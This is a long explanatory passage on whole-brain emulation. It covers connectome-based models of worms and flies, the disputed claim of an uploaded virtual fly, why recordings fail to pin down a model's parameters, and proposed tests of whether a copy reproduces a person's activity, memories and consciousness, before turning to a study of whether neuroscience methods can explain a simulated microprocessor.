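|---|---|---|
| Number of synapses, n | Different for each pair | Connectome |
| Sign, s | +1 or −1 | Software's prediction of which chemical the neuron releases |
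| Effect of one synapse, W | 0.275 millivolts (mV) | Tuned by the researchers |
| Resting voltage and threshold | −52 mV and −45 mV | Earlier experiments and models |
| Time constants, T and τ | 20 and 5 milliseconds | Earlier experiments and models |
| Delay, and pause after a spike | 1.8 and 2.2 milliseconds | Earlier experiments and models |

Only *n* comes directly from the wiring. The values in the last four rows are the same for every neuron, though real neurons differ.

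Two excitatory neurons, A and B, each connected to the other by 200 synapses, show how much the other numbers matter. If A spikes once, it adds 200 × 0.275 = 55 mV to the push on B. The push fades faster than B's voltage can follow, so the voltage would rise by only about 16% of that, or 8.7 mV. But B needs only 7 mV to reach its threshold, so it spikes about 6 milliseconds after A and then excites A in the same way.

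| Change to the model | What happens after A spikes once |
|---|---|
| None | A and B keep setting each other off, each spiking about 80 times a second |
| Every synapse is 30% weaker | B's voltage rises by 6.1 mV, and B stays silent |
| B's threshold is 2 mV higher | B needs 9 mV and gets 8.7 mV, so it stays silent |
| B is inhibitory | B spikes once and lowers A's voltage, and both fall silent |

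The same wiring can therefore produce endless activity, a single reply or nothing.

### Forty years with the worm's wiring

In 1986, after about 15 years of work, John White and colleagues published the wiring of *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons. They pieced it together from images of several animals. Nobody has yet built a computer model that does everything the worm does.

Zanichelli and colleagues describe several attempts, including OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011 and simulates the worm's neurons and body. Its developers had few electrical recordings, so they took many properties of the neurons' ion channels from other species. The simulated neurons can make the body crawl, but the body doesn't yet send sensory signals back.

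BAAIWorm, from 2024, does connect the body back to the brain. It has 96 muscles and 136 detailed neurons, fewer than half of the worm's total. It performs one of the worm's behaviours, zigzagging towards food much as a living worm does. The researchers checked their models of single neurons against recordings from five representative neurons. Nobody had measured the synapses' properties, so the researchers adjusted them until the network's activity resembled recordings from worms.

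Davy Deng, a doctoral student working on digital models of small animals' brains, concludes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain. He is probably right, but the forty years without a working model of the worm are weaker evidence for this than they seem. For most of that time, researchers couldn't record from many of the worm's neurons at once, and until 2005 they couldn't control individual neurons with light (optogenetics). Also, only a few of the worm's neurons seem to produce spikes, so the equations above suit it badly.

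### Stimulating the worm's neurons one by one

A better test is to activate a neuron, see which others respond, and compare the result with what the wiring predicts. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, did this in 113 worms. They had modified the worms so that light could activate each neuron and neurons glowed more brightly when active. Every 30 seconds they activated one neuron in a worm's head and watched the others.

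They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all the pairs in the head. In 1,310 of them, or 6%, activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other. The standard of proof was strict, so many of the remaining pairs may also affect each other.

The researchers simulated how activity would spread through the whole network. Checking whether each responding pair shared a synapse wasn't enough, because a signal can reach a neuron through others in between. They took the strength of each connection from the wiring data and its sign (excitatory or inhibitory) from the genes each neuron uses, and made standard assumptions about timing.

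Neurons that shared a synapse were more likely to affect each other, and pairs with stronger predicted responses tended to have stronger measured ones. But across all pairs, the predicted sizes were less accurate than guessing the average response for every pair. The researchers then used a computer to find the connection strengths and signs that best fitted the measurements, without adding any connections. This improved the match, but it was still poor.

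Some of the missing signals seem to be chemical. Neurons can release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that drift to other cells without crossing a synapse. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in mutant worms that can't release these molecules normally, and the wiring predicted the mutants' responses somewhat better than those of ordinary worms. The clearest case is the neuron RID, which has only a few weak connections. Activating it in ordinary worms produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the simulation had predicted would hardly respond. In the mutants, these responses were weak or absent.

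This is good evidence that the worm's wiring diagram leaves out signals that act within seconds. How much of the mismatch those signals explain is less clear, because the match was poor in the mutants too. The simulation's assumptions may have been wrong, and the modified worms moved much less than normal ones even before the researchers immobilised them. Drifting chemicals may also matter more in an animal one millimetre long because, as Randi and colleagues note, distance might slow or weaken such signals in larger brains.

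### A fly brain that predicts experiments

The fruit fly's wiring has been more useful. Shiu and colleagues modeled 127,400 neurons, using the equations above for every one. They ignored the neurons' shapes, gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells), neuropeptides, and internal states like hunger. They also assumed that every neuron is silent until something excites it. They adjusted only *W*, choosing a value at which strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons made a motor neuron called MN9 fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 helps the fly extend its proboscis, the tube it eats with.

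To check that the wiring mattered, the researchers shuffled the connection strengths at random and activated the sugar-sensing neurons again. MN9 fired strongly in every run with the real wiring, but in only 1 of 100 runs with shuffled wiring.

They then used the model to predict which of 106 types of neuron would make a fly extend its proboscis, and tested each type in living flies by activating it with light. The model picked out 11 types, of which 10 worked. Of the 95 types it had ruled out, 4 also worked. So the model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. Most types had no effect, so predicting "no" every time would have been right about 92 of them, or 87%. But that would have missed all 14 types that worked, and the model found 10 of them.

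Of the 164 testable predictions, 91% held. Excluding the 106 types of neuron, 84% held. Some of the correct predictions would have been hard to guess. Researchers had thought that one group of taste neurons attracted flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons made MN9 fire less, but couldn't silence it when the sugar signal was strong. Experiments on living flies confirmed both predictions.

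Shiu and colleagues also tested the model on a circuit they hadn't used to choose *W*, which makes flies groom their antennae. In this circuit, two groups of touch neurons connect to the same neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the group with 103 synapses would strongly activate that neuron, and recordings from flies confirmed this. Synapse counts alone would have suggested that both groups would activate it.

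The model's mistakes also show what it leaves out. A neuron called Phantom makes living flies extend their proboscis, probably by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. In the model, the second neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it does nothing. The model also failed for Usnea, a neuron that seems to need neuropeptides to function.

Some guesses about the missing numbers mattered more than others. When the researchers weakened every synapse by 30% and increased the sensory input to compensate, accuracy fell only from 91% to 85%. But they had assumed that the chemical glutamate is always inhibitory, although in flies it can also be excitatory. When they made it excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

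These results are compatible with the ones from the worm. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions about circuits that lead fairly directly from a sense organ to a movement, and they didn't trust the model's exact firing rates. Randi and colleagues asked how strongly each neuron would affect every other, which is closer to what an emulation of a mind would have to get right.

### A fly in a virtual body

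In March 2026 Eon Systems, the company where Shiu now works, posted a video of a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to groom and then eating. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company claims to have connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a body. According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, went further and wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly".

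Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The team combined published parts, including Shiu's brain model and a virtual body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, their software turns events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, calculates how the brain model responds, and turns the activity of a few of the model's neurons into commands for the body. For example, virtual dust activates touch neurons on the antennae, which excite a neuron that triggers grooming. A separate controller then moves the legs.

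The team took these controllers from earlier work, where researchers had trained them to imitate living flies' movements. The team also chose by hand how strongly a neuron's activity should turn the body or speed it up. The demonstration uses only a handful of the more than one thousand neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to the rest of its nervous system. The team added a separate model of the visual system, but they describe its activity as "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does.

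Critics objected mainly to the word "uploaded". Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon and president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, says in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* that he had warned the company not to claim it had uploaded a fly without very good evidence. Andregg acknowledged that the team couldn't trace the fly's real motor neurons, because nobody had scanned its body.

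The most serious criticism, from the Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, is that a body with built-in routines for walking and grooming can turn almost any signal into convincing behaviour, and so may hide mistakes in the brain model. The foundation suggests that even a random number generator could make such a body look like a fly. It also argues that the virtual world may be so simple that only one action ever makes sense.

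This is a good reason not to treat the video as evidence of an emulation, but the brain model may still have contributed to the fly's behavior. Shiu and colleagues had already shown that the real wiring links sugar to feeding and touch to grooming. The team could test how much the wiring contributes in the video by shuffling the connection strengths, as in the earlier study, and leaving the body unchanged. If the fly still found its food and groomed at the right moments, the body and the hand-chosen links would account for most of this behavior. Eon Systems reports no such test, and says its results don't prove that structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does.

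### Why recordings may not settle the numbers

A connectome doesn't supply most of the numbers a model needs, so researchers often adjust them until the model's activity matches recordings. But several sets of numbers may fit the recordings equally well.

Some of these ambiguities are harmless. Suppose we double the effect of every synapse in the fly model and also double the gap between the resting voltage and the threshold. Every voltage change is then twice as large, but the voltage must rise twice as far to reach the threshold, so the neurons spike at exactly the same times.

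A recording can also fail to show whether a neuron excites or inhibits others. If the neuron stays silent throughout, a model that treats it as excitatory and one that treats it as inhibitory can both match the recording perfectly, but they will behave differently when the neuron fires. Recording for longer might not help if the neuron rarely fires, but activating it once with light would. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want many more experiments in which researchers stimulate neurons as well as record from them.

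In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder showed that even a tiny circuit can have this problem. Crabs and lobsters have a small group of neurons that moves the stomach muscles in a steady rhythm. The researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit, each with different synapse strengths and neuron properties. Many versions produced almost indistinguishable rhythms even though their synapse strengths and neuron properties were very different.

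This makes it hard to work out the numbers from the rhythm, though it also means a model can get many of them wrong and still produce the rhythm. But two circuits that share a rhythm might respond differently to a drug or a new input, so a model that matches a person's ordinary brain activity could still react to something unfamiliar in a way the person wouldn't.

Knowing the wiring reduces the number of possibilities. In 2025 Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar used pairs of artificial networks to study by how much. In each pair, a teacher network stood in for a real brain, and a student network had the same wiring but unknown neuron properties, which were adjusted during training. When they trained the student only to perform the teacher's task, it often learned to do so with different internal activity. When they also trained it to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's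 neurons, the activity of the unrecorded neurons often came to match too.

The number of neurons they needed to record depended less on the size of the network than on how varied its activity was. If a thousand neurons always rise and fall in combinations of the same ten patterns, recording a few dozen of them may be enough to work out what the rest are doing. This is encouraging, because nobody can record from all of a human brain. But the student network had the correct wiring and the right kind of equation. If a brain also sends signals that the equation leaves out, as RID does in the worm, there may be no set of numbers that makes the model accurate. A human brain's activity may also be so varied that even a small fraction of its neurons would be far more than anyone can record.

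Researchers can also fill in missing numbers by training a model to do what the real circuit does. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues did this for the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They wired the model according to the connectome and trained it to detect motion, and it then predicted the responses of many of the neurons. This method only works if researchers know what task the circuit performs. The neuroscientist Ila Fiete, also interviewed by the McGovern Institute, says the challenge is to extend such methods to a whole brain, since we don't know what most of its circuits do.

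### How much detail is enough

Neuroscientists disagree about what a model must include to count as an emulation. Jeffrey Brown, another doctoral student interviewed by the institute, says some researchers think recordings of what neurons do would be enough, while others insist on accurate biophysics.

The main candidates for missing detail are:

- **Dendrites**, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its inputs. The fly model adds all inputs together at a single point, but in a real neuron, two inputs close together on one branch can have a different effect from the same inputs far apart.
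- **Neuromodulators**, chemicals like dopamine and serotonin that change how large groups of neurons respond. A hungry fly and a full one may have nearly the same wiring and still react differently to sugar.
- **Glia**, such as the astrocytes that help regulate synapses.
- **Molecular states** inside neurons, which affect how easily they fire and how their synapses change over hours or days.

People who expect a simple model to be enough can point out that Shiu and colleagues left out all four and still got most of their predictions right. They can add that animals tolerate a good deal of variation. Worms of the same age and sex behave in much the same ways, even though as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ from one animal to another.

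People who expect to need more detail can answer that the fly model covers only a few simple behaviours for about a second. Learning and hunger hardly matter over such a short time, but they may determine most of what an animal does over a week. The variation between worms is also a weak argument if the aim is to copy a particular person, since some of the differences between two people's brains presumably make them different people.

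*Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe, 2026) argues that the right amount of detail depends on what a model is supposed to explain. A model can get every individual spike wrong and still be right about a region's average activity. This seems correct, and it partly explains why the dispute has lasted so long. Someone who wants to predict whether a fly will extend its proboscis needs far less detail than someone who wants to preserve a person's memories.

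Including every detail just in case isn't practical. Bossard and colleagues cite a detailed model of part of a rat's cortex that takes about six days on clusters with 120 processors to simulate ten minutes of activity, more than 800 times slower than real time. Researchers would also have to measure each extra detail in the brain they want to copy.

Small animals offer a way to find out which details matter. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting as much data as possible from the same individual worms, fish and flies. An experiment could go like this:

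1. Activate a living animal's neurons one at a time and record how the others respond.
2. Preserve the same animal and map its wiring and as many of its molecules as possible.
3. Build a detailed model from the map and some of the recordings, and test it on the remaining ones.
4. Remove one kind of detail, such as neuropeptides, refit the model and test it again.

If removing a detail from the model makes its predictions no worse, the model didn't need that detail for those predictions, but if they get much worse, it probably did. Researchers can sometimes remove the same thing from the animal. A model without neuropeptides should predict worms that can't release them better than it predicts ordinary worms, and Randi and colleagues saw a small difference of this kind. Others have begun to run Randi's stimulation experiment on models. In *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces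 C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025), researchers stimulated simulated worm neurons one at a time to produce a map they could compare with Randi's.

Such an experiment would have to last long enough for the detail to matter. Removing the learning rules from a model might change nothing in the first ten seconds but ruin its predictions by the next day. Longer tests need much more data, but the longest recordings from small animals still cover only a tiny part of their lives.

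Researchers don't expect to be able to record from every neuron in a mammal's brain any time soon. Zanichelli and colleagues hope to learn from small animals how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its behaviour, then apply the same rules to a mammal's brain map. This will work only if the rules also hold in mammals. Flies and fish are probably better guides to the human brain than worms, because worm neurons mostly don't spike and rely heavily on chemicals that drift between cells. Even then, someone would have to check the rules on human neurons, perhaps in tissue removed during surgery, before using them to fill in the missing numbers for 86 billion cells.

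## Checking whether the copy is the mind that was scanned

Suppose researchers have scanned someone's brain, filled in the missing numbers and started the model, and it greets the person's sister by name. A language model trained on the person's diary could do that too. To find out whether the machine contains this person's mind, testers have to compare both its behavior and its internal workings with the original's.

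There is no agreed way to do this. Zanichelli and colleagues count the lack of standard criteria among the field's main problems, and they propose scales of their own. Four of them rate what a model does, from 0 for nothing at all to 3:

| What the scale rates | A rating of 1 | A rating of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of behaviour | Simple responses to stimuli | Complex behaviour arising from the whole system |
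| Personality | A few basic traits | A complete personality |
| Range of situations | Some familiar ones | Unfamiliar ones too |
| Learning | Over seconds | Over years |

Other scales rate how the model works, including how accurate its wiring is and whether its synapses change. A model must reach a minimum standard on these to count as an emulation, but it could meet that standard and still be inaccurate. No existing model scores highly on every scale.

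A model could also get top marks while emulating the wrong person. To reach the "individual" level of Sandberg and Bostrom's success criteria, an emulation must be closer to the original person than to anyone else, so testers also need to compare it with other people.

They could run five checks, which go roughly from the weakest to the strongest:

1. Does the copy predict brain activity that its builders didn't use?
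2. Does it respond correctly when someone disturbs it?
3. Does it behave correctly in new situations?
4. Does it learn as the original would?
5. Does it have the person's memories and character?

### Predicting brain activity

For the first check, builders fit the model to some of the recordings, and testers measure how well it predicts the rest. Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) set up the first public test of this kind for an entire vertebrate brain in *ZAPBench*. They recorded 71,721 neurons in a young zebrafish for two hours while it watched nine kinds of visual scene. A model must predict the next half-minute of activity from either the last few seconds or the last four minutes. The neurons glow more when they are active, and the model's score is the average difference between their predicted and recorded brightness. One kind of scene appears only in the test.

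The researchers compared the models with two simple methods. One predicts that each neuron's activity will stay at its recent average, and the other predicts that each neuron will do what it usually did at the same point in earlier showings of the scene. Most models beat both on average. But when models were given only a few seconds of activity and had to predict half a minute ahead, 53 of 120 runs beat the method based on earlier showings.

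According to *Aster* (2026), the best model designed by people has an error of 0.0182, roughly 2% of a neuron's baseline brightness, when it predicts one step (about 0.9 seconds) ahead. But a model can get a small error by predicting that little will change in the next second. Nobody knows how low the error could go, because the fish's brain is partly random. The recordings are also too slow to show individual spikes.

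*Aster* describes an automated system that wrote a program with the same error, using 190 times less computing power. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) had already reported tests of AI-written programs on the benchmark. These programs only have to predict the activity of a fish's brain, so there is no particular reason to expect them to work like one.

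Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, tested how much this matters. They used a simulated zebrafish, so they knew exactly how its circuit of 36 units worked. A language model wrote and improved programs that predicted the units' activity. When the fish watched familiar patterns, the best program's errors were almost ten times smaller than those of standard forecasting methods. Its predictions became much worse when the fish saw a pattern that the researchers had held back. In the simulated fish's circuit, one group of units takes its input from an earlier group, but the program mostly left out that input and had the units in the later group drive one another.

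The researchers then gave the language model a list of the circuit's connections, without their strengths. The best program did far better on the new pattern and identified which connections were excitatory and which were inhibitory. This is encouraging for brain emulation because a scan provides this kind of list. But the simulated circuit was tiny and free of noise, and the researchers could record all of it.

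A correct model can also fail this check. When the researchers ran the true circuit without input representing what the fish was seeing, its activity died away, and its predictions were less accurate than assuming that nothing would change. To test a human copy fairly, testers would have to give it everything the person saw, heard and felt during the recording, including signals from inside the body.

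### Would the right model win?

Researchers often compare several models of a brain area and prefer the one that best matches the recordings. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested whether this method would pick the right model if it was among the candidates. They used artificial image-recognition networks in place of brains because they knew how those networks were built. One network stood in for the brain, and they compared networks of six different designs to see which matched it best. One of the six had the same design as the stand-in, but its training had usually started from different random numbers.

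The most common method tries to predict each unit's response from a weighted sum of the candidate's responses. The correct design scored highest for most layers of the networks, but a wrong one scored highest for several. In one case, the scores would have led researchers to conclude that the "brain" had feedback loops when it had none. A second method, which compares how similarly two networks respond to pairs of images, always ranked the correct design first in this test, though sometimes only narrowly. Recording more units and using more natural images both helped. But when the researchers compared 12 networks from one broad family with 14 from another, the two families' scores overlapped in many layers.

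These were ideal conditions, with no noise and the right answer among the candidates, so the method should do worse on real brains. Han and colleagues also found that one network predicted the activity of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex about as well as it predicted another network with the same architecture. A model can therefore score as high as the method allows and still be wrong.

This is a smaller problem for brain emulation than for most models of the brain, because builders take the overall design from the scan rather than inferring it from activity. But it still affects anything the scan misses. For example, two versions of a copy that differ only in how they handle neuropeptides might fit the recordings about equally well.

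### How close is close enough?

If someone sees the same picture on Monday and on Tuesday, their neurons will respond a little differently each time. A copy that matched Monday's recording exactly would therefore fail to match Tuesday's. Testers should instead ask whether the copy differs from the person by more than the person differs from themselves. Suppose they count the spikes that a few thousand neurons produce in response to each of many pictures, and get these invented results:

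| Comparison | Average difference per neuron |
|---|---|
| The person on Monday and on Tuesday | 4 spikes |
| The copy and the person | 5 spikes |
| Other people and the person | 12 spikes |

This copy isn't quite as close to the person as the person is to themselves, but it is far closer than anyone else. (In practice, testers would first have to decide which of another person's neurons to compare with which, and nobody can yet record thousands of neurons across a living person's brain.)

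*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar comparison for models of brains in general. A model passes if, after a correction for noise, it is no further from individual brains than those brains are from one another. A model of a whole organism must pass the same kind of test for its behaviour. Some models are already close to passing for particular brain areas. In an area that helps monkeys recognise objects, models are about 90% as similar to a monkey's brain as another monkey's brain is, but in part of the frontal cortex the best models are still far behind. This standard is much too low for a copy of a particular person. In the table, it would accept a difference of 12 spikes, so almost any other human brain would pass.

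Comparing the copy with the person's own variation can go wrong in two ways. Poor equipment makes the person's sessions look more different from each other than they are, which makes the test easier to pass unless testers correct for it. A copy can also score too well because it varies too little. Suppose a neuron is equally likely to produce 10 or 14 spikes in each session. The average squared difference between two sessions is 8, but a copy that always produces 12 spikes has an average squared difference of 4 from any session. It scores better than the person, even though the person's neuron never produces 12 spikes. So testers should also check that the copy varies as much as the person, and in the same way.

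### Disturbances, new situations and learning

A recording of undisturbed activity shows only what the brain happened to do. Testers learn more by disturbing the original and the copy in the same way and comparing their responses. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski did this with their simulated fish by pushing the circuit into an extreme state and watching it settle. The program built without wiring data produced oscillations that the circuit didn't, and its error was more than five times that of the program built with data on which connections existed.

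Kanai and Ma defend a version of functionalism that depends on how a system's parts respond to interference, and it calls for the same test. Testers can activate chosen neurons with light in a fish or a fly, but in a living person they can mostly use only magnetic pulses through the skull or drugs such as anaesthetics, which affect many neurons at once. A copy could match these broad effects and still have mistakes in its finer circuits.

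New situations are a good test because a model can do well in familiar ones by relying on coincidences. A copy fitted to someone's behaviour in a quiet laboratory might do badly in an argument. But if the scan destroys the brain, testers must record the person's reactions beforehand, and then the copy will remember the test. For example, if the person watched a frightening film the day before the scan, the copy will remember watching it. Testers could make the comparison fairer by using the person's reaction to a second viewing, or by showing the copy a different film that frightens people about as much.

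Testing how the copy learns takes longer. The person could spend the week before the scan learning to draw while seeing their hand only in a mirror. The copy would then learn another skill of the same kind, and testers would compare how fast it improves, what mistakes it makes and how much it forgets overnight with the person's results. This should expose a copy whose synapses never change. But to get the top rating on the scale that Zanichelli and colleagues use for learning, a copy has to learn over years. Once the original is dead, nobody can find out how those years would have changed them, so testers could check only that the copy changes in ways that are plausible for someone like the original.

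### Fifty private facts

Testers can check the copy's memory with a quiz. Before the scan, the person writes down 50 facts that they have never told anyone or recorded anywhere, such as what they called an imaginary friend. They add three plausible but false alternatives to each, a computer shuffles the options, and a lawyer keeps the correct answers in a sealed envelope. Later the copy takes the quiz and gets 25 right.

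If the copy were guessing blindly, it would have a 1 in 4 chance on each question and would get 12.5 right on average. The chance of getting at least 25 is:

P(25 or more) = Σ C(50, k) × 0.25ᵏ × 0.75⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 25 to 50
≈ 0.0001225, or about 1 in 8,160

C(50, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* answers are right. At these odds, testers can reasonably rule out blind guessing.

The copy's score of about 25 doesn't yet rule out informed guessing. Someone who knew the person well might realize that the person would never have called an imaginary friend Gerald. If a good guesser gets 40% of the questions right, the chance of scoring 25 or more is about 1 in 10. Testers should therefore give the same quiz to the person's friends and to a language model trained on the person's messages. If they also score about 25, the copy's result is no evidence that anything came from the scan.

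A score of 25 is also rather low. If the copy either remembers a fact or guesses blindly, the best estimate is that it remembered about 17 facts and guessed 8 of the other 33 correctly. If the person retook the quiz just before the scan and got 48 right, the same reasoning suggests that they remembered about 47 facts, so the copy would have lost nearly two-thirds of them. The result would be strong evidence that some memories survived but many were lost.

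Testers should grade the copy's answers against what the person believed, even where the person was wrong. If someone misremembers the colour of their first bicycle, a faithful copy will make the same mistake. That mistake is better evidence than a correct answer, which could have come from an old photograph. Testers should also ask about a few events that never happened, to catch a copy that invents memories, as a language model might.

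Even a score of 50 out of 50 would show only that the information had reached the copy. If software could find these facts in the scan and store them in a list, the list would do just as well without having a mind, so the quiz is useful only alongside the other checks. The quiz is also a poor test of character. To test that, old friends could try to tell the copy's answers from answers the person gave before the scan, without being told which were which. They should also try this with two sets of the person's own answers from different weeks, since the way a person answers varies over time.

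### Asking the copy whether it is conscious

If asked whether it is conscious, a copy that passes all five checks will say yes whether or not it is, because it reproduces whatever made the original say yes.

We can write this as a rule for updating beliefs:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(yes, if computation is enough) ÷ P(yes, if it isn't)

For a faithful copy, both probabilities are close to 1, so the odds stay the same. Someone who was 60% confident that computation is enough should still be 60% confident after the interview. Longer answers don't help either, because both theories predict every word, even when the copy describes the taste of coffee or gets upset that nobody believes it. If the copy said no, testers should suspect a fault in the copying.

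A digital copy that passed every check would still be evidence against Penrose's view that human understanding involves something no computer can do. If he is right, the copy should fail somewhere, perhaps in mathematics. Passing wouldn't count against integrated information theory or Seth's view that only living things are conscious, since neither predicts that the copy would behave differently from the original.

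Chandaria and colleagues argue that self-reports aren't enough even for people who think consciousness is just a matter of behaviour. Such people would also want the reports to fit what the system does next. If it says it is confused, for example, it should slow down, ask questions or make more mistakes. This is a sensible test for a chatbot, but a faithful copy would pass it easily, so it can't tell us whether computation is enough for consciousness.

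### Tests designed for consciousness

The American philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed two tests that try to do better. She developed the first, the AI Consciousness Test, with the astrophysicist Edwin Turner. Testers ask a machine about ideas such as swapping bodies with someone or surviving death, which people understand easily because they have experiences. They keep the machine from learning what people have said about consciousness, so that it can't just repeat it.

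This precaution makes sense for an AI built from scratch, but a copy of an adult would already know these ideas from the films, funerals and conversations about souls that it remembers. Erasing those memories would make the copy less faithful. It probably wouldn't help much either, because the copy would still have whatever leads people to come up with such ideas themselves.

In Schneider's chip test, surgeons replace a small part of a person's brain with a chip and ask whether any experience is missing. The test could catch a bad chip. If the person says the left half of the room has disappeared, the chip isn't doing what the tissue did. But the test couldn't show that a perfect chip preserves experience, for the same reason that Chalmers's switching experiment couldn't. It would be most informative if engineers tried many kinds of chip over many years and every one caused a loss. We would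 then have some reason to doubt that chips can preserve experience at all.

Chandaria and colleagues' framework weighs evidence that a system is conscious by how much someone believes each theory of consciousness. It groups the theories by what consciousness depends on in each: behaviour, computation, a system's physical causal structure, a living body, or a body's interaction with its surroundings. In a simplified example, a copy on an ordinary computer has the right behaviour and computation but nothing else on the list. Someone who gives 60% of their belief to theories based on behaviour or computation will be about 60% confident that the copy is conscious, while someone who gives them 20% will be about 20% confident on the same evidence. The framework shows what these two people disagree about, but not which of them is right.

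Someone might believe a brain emulation's reports of its feelings but not a chatbot's. Chandaria and colleagues point out that language models learn to reproduce human conversation, so imitation could explain anything they say about their feelings. An emulation talks about its feelings because it reproduces the mechanism that made the original person talk about theirs. This makes it a stronger candidate for consciousness, though a critic can still say that the mechanism needs living tissue to produce consciousness. We also know of no conscious machine against which to calibrate tests of machine consciousness.

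### Two copies

Shores (2011) suggests that philosophers could learn about the mind and the self from why brain emulation succeeds or fails. This is plausible for the mind, as the case of Penrose shows, but much less plausible for the question of whether the person has survived.

Passing every check can't be enough to make a copy the original person. Suppose technicians start two copies, A and B, from the same scan, and both pass every check, with the same score on the 50 private facts. If passing made each of them the original person, A and B would be the same person. They plainly aren't, since A can be talking to a journalist in Paris while B is asleep in Oslo. The same problem arises if the scan leaves the brain unharmed, because the original person then exists alongside the copy.

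On psychological views of survival, which go back to the English philosopher John Locke, a person continues to exist as long as their memories and character continue in the right way. To handle duplication, people who hold these views usually add that there must be only one successor. This has the odd result that copy A could be you until someone in another building starts copy B. The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought instead that we should care about the continuation of our psychology, and that it matters much less whether the result is strictly the same person. On his view, someone facing the scanner could regard two copies as about as good as ordinary survival.

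The American philosopher Eric Olson has defended a biological view, which holds that each of us is a human animal and survives only as long as that animal stays alive. On this view, if the scan destroys the brain, the person dies, and A and B are new beings with that person's memories.

People who hold these views can agree about every test result and still disagree about who survived. The copies can't settle it either, because both would remember lying down in the scanner and feel sure they had woken up.

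## Reading the thoughts of a mind that is running on a machine

Suppose a copy has passed every check, and the people running it can pause it and look up every number it stores. They still won't know what it believes or remembers, because a number's meaning depends on how the rest of the machine uses it. In a home computer of the 1980s, the number 65 could be a player's score, the letter A or an instruction to the processor. An emulation's numbers are harder to interpret, since they stand for things like voltages and synapse strengths. Kording (2011), in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, expected better tools to shift neuroscience's main difficulty from obtaining data to interpreting it.

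### A processor studied as if it were a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested neuroscientists' methods on a machine that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and early Atari consoles. Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) connect. Because every transistor follows a known rule, this wiring diagram was enough to simulate the chip perfectly. Jonas and Kording had the simulated chip start up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as if it were an animal's behaviour.

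"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes removing transistors one at a time from a simulated chip and checking whether each of three video games still started, much as neurologists learn from brain damage. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing some of the rest stopped only one game. These transistors do simple jobs, like helping to add two digits, that only that game needed, but a careless researcher might mistake one for a transistor dedicated to Donkey Kong.

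They also recorded every transistor and analysed the recordings in several standard ways. (In the table, the accumulator is the register that holds the results of arithmetic.)

| Method | What it found | What was wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors that responded strongly to brightness | The five they examined have no direct role in setting brightness |
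| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Check whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | The registers influence the accumulator, which is true | In Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers |
| Summarise all the activity as a few patterns | Patterns that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | These signals are real but explain little about how the chip works |

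An engineering student could explain that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. None of the methods revealed this cycle, even with perfect data. Physics Today's *Mind-reading computers* (2013) suggests that building a simulated brain might convincingly show that its builders understand the brain. The processor is a counterexample, because the methods failed to explain it even though the simulation was perfect.

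Jonas and Kording see little reason to expect these methods to work better on brains than on the chip. They point out that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it is small, has only one type of transistor and does nothing at random. But they agree that we should be careful about generalising from chips to brains. Brains work more slowly than the chip but do far more at once, each neuron has many more inputs than a transistor, and neighbouring neurons may be more likely to share a job, so the organisation of brains may suit the methods better.

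Their choice of experiments is a bigger limitation. Starting a game uses many parts of the chip at once, and they acknowledge that they might have learned more by removing transistors while the chip repeated a single operation. People inspecting an emulation could design much better experiments, such as restarting it from the same saved state a thousand times and changing one thing in what it sees. So the study is good evidence that complete data aren't enough, but weaker evidence that well-chosen experiments would also fail.

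### How to build a decoder

Researchers can sometimes read a brain's states without understanding how the brain works. They record its activity when they know what the person is seeing, hearing or trying to say, fit a rule that links the two, and test the rule on new cases. Physics Today describes an early example in which 15 patients with electrodes on the part of the brain that interprets speech listened to words and sentences. A computer learned to reconstruct the sounds from the recorded brain activity.

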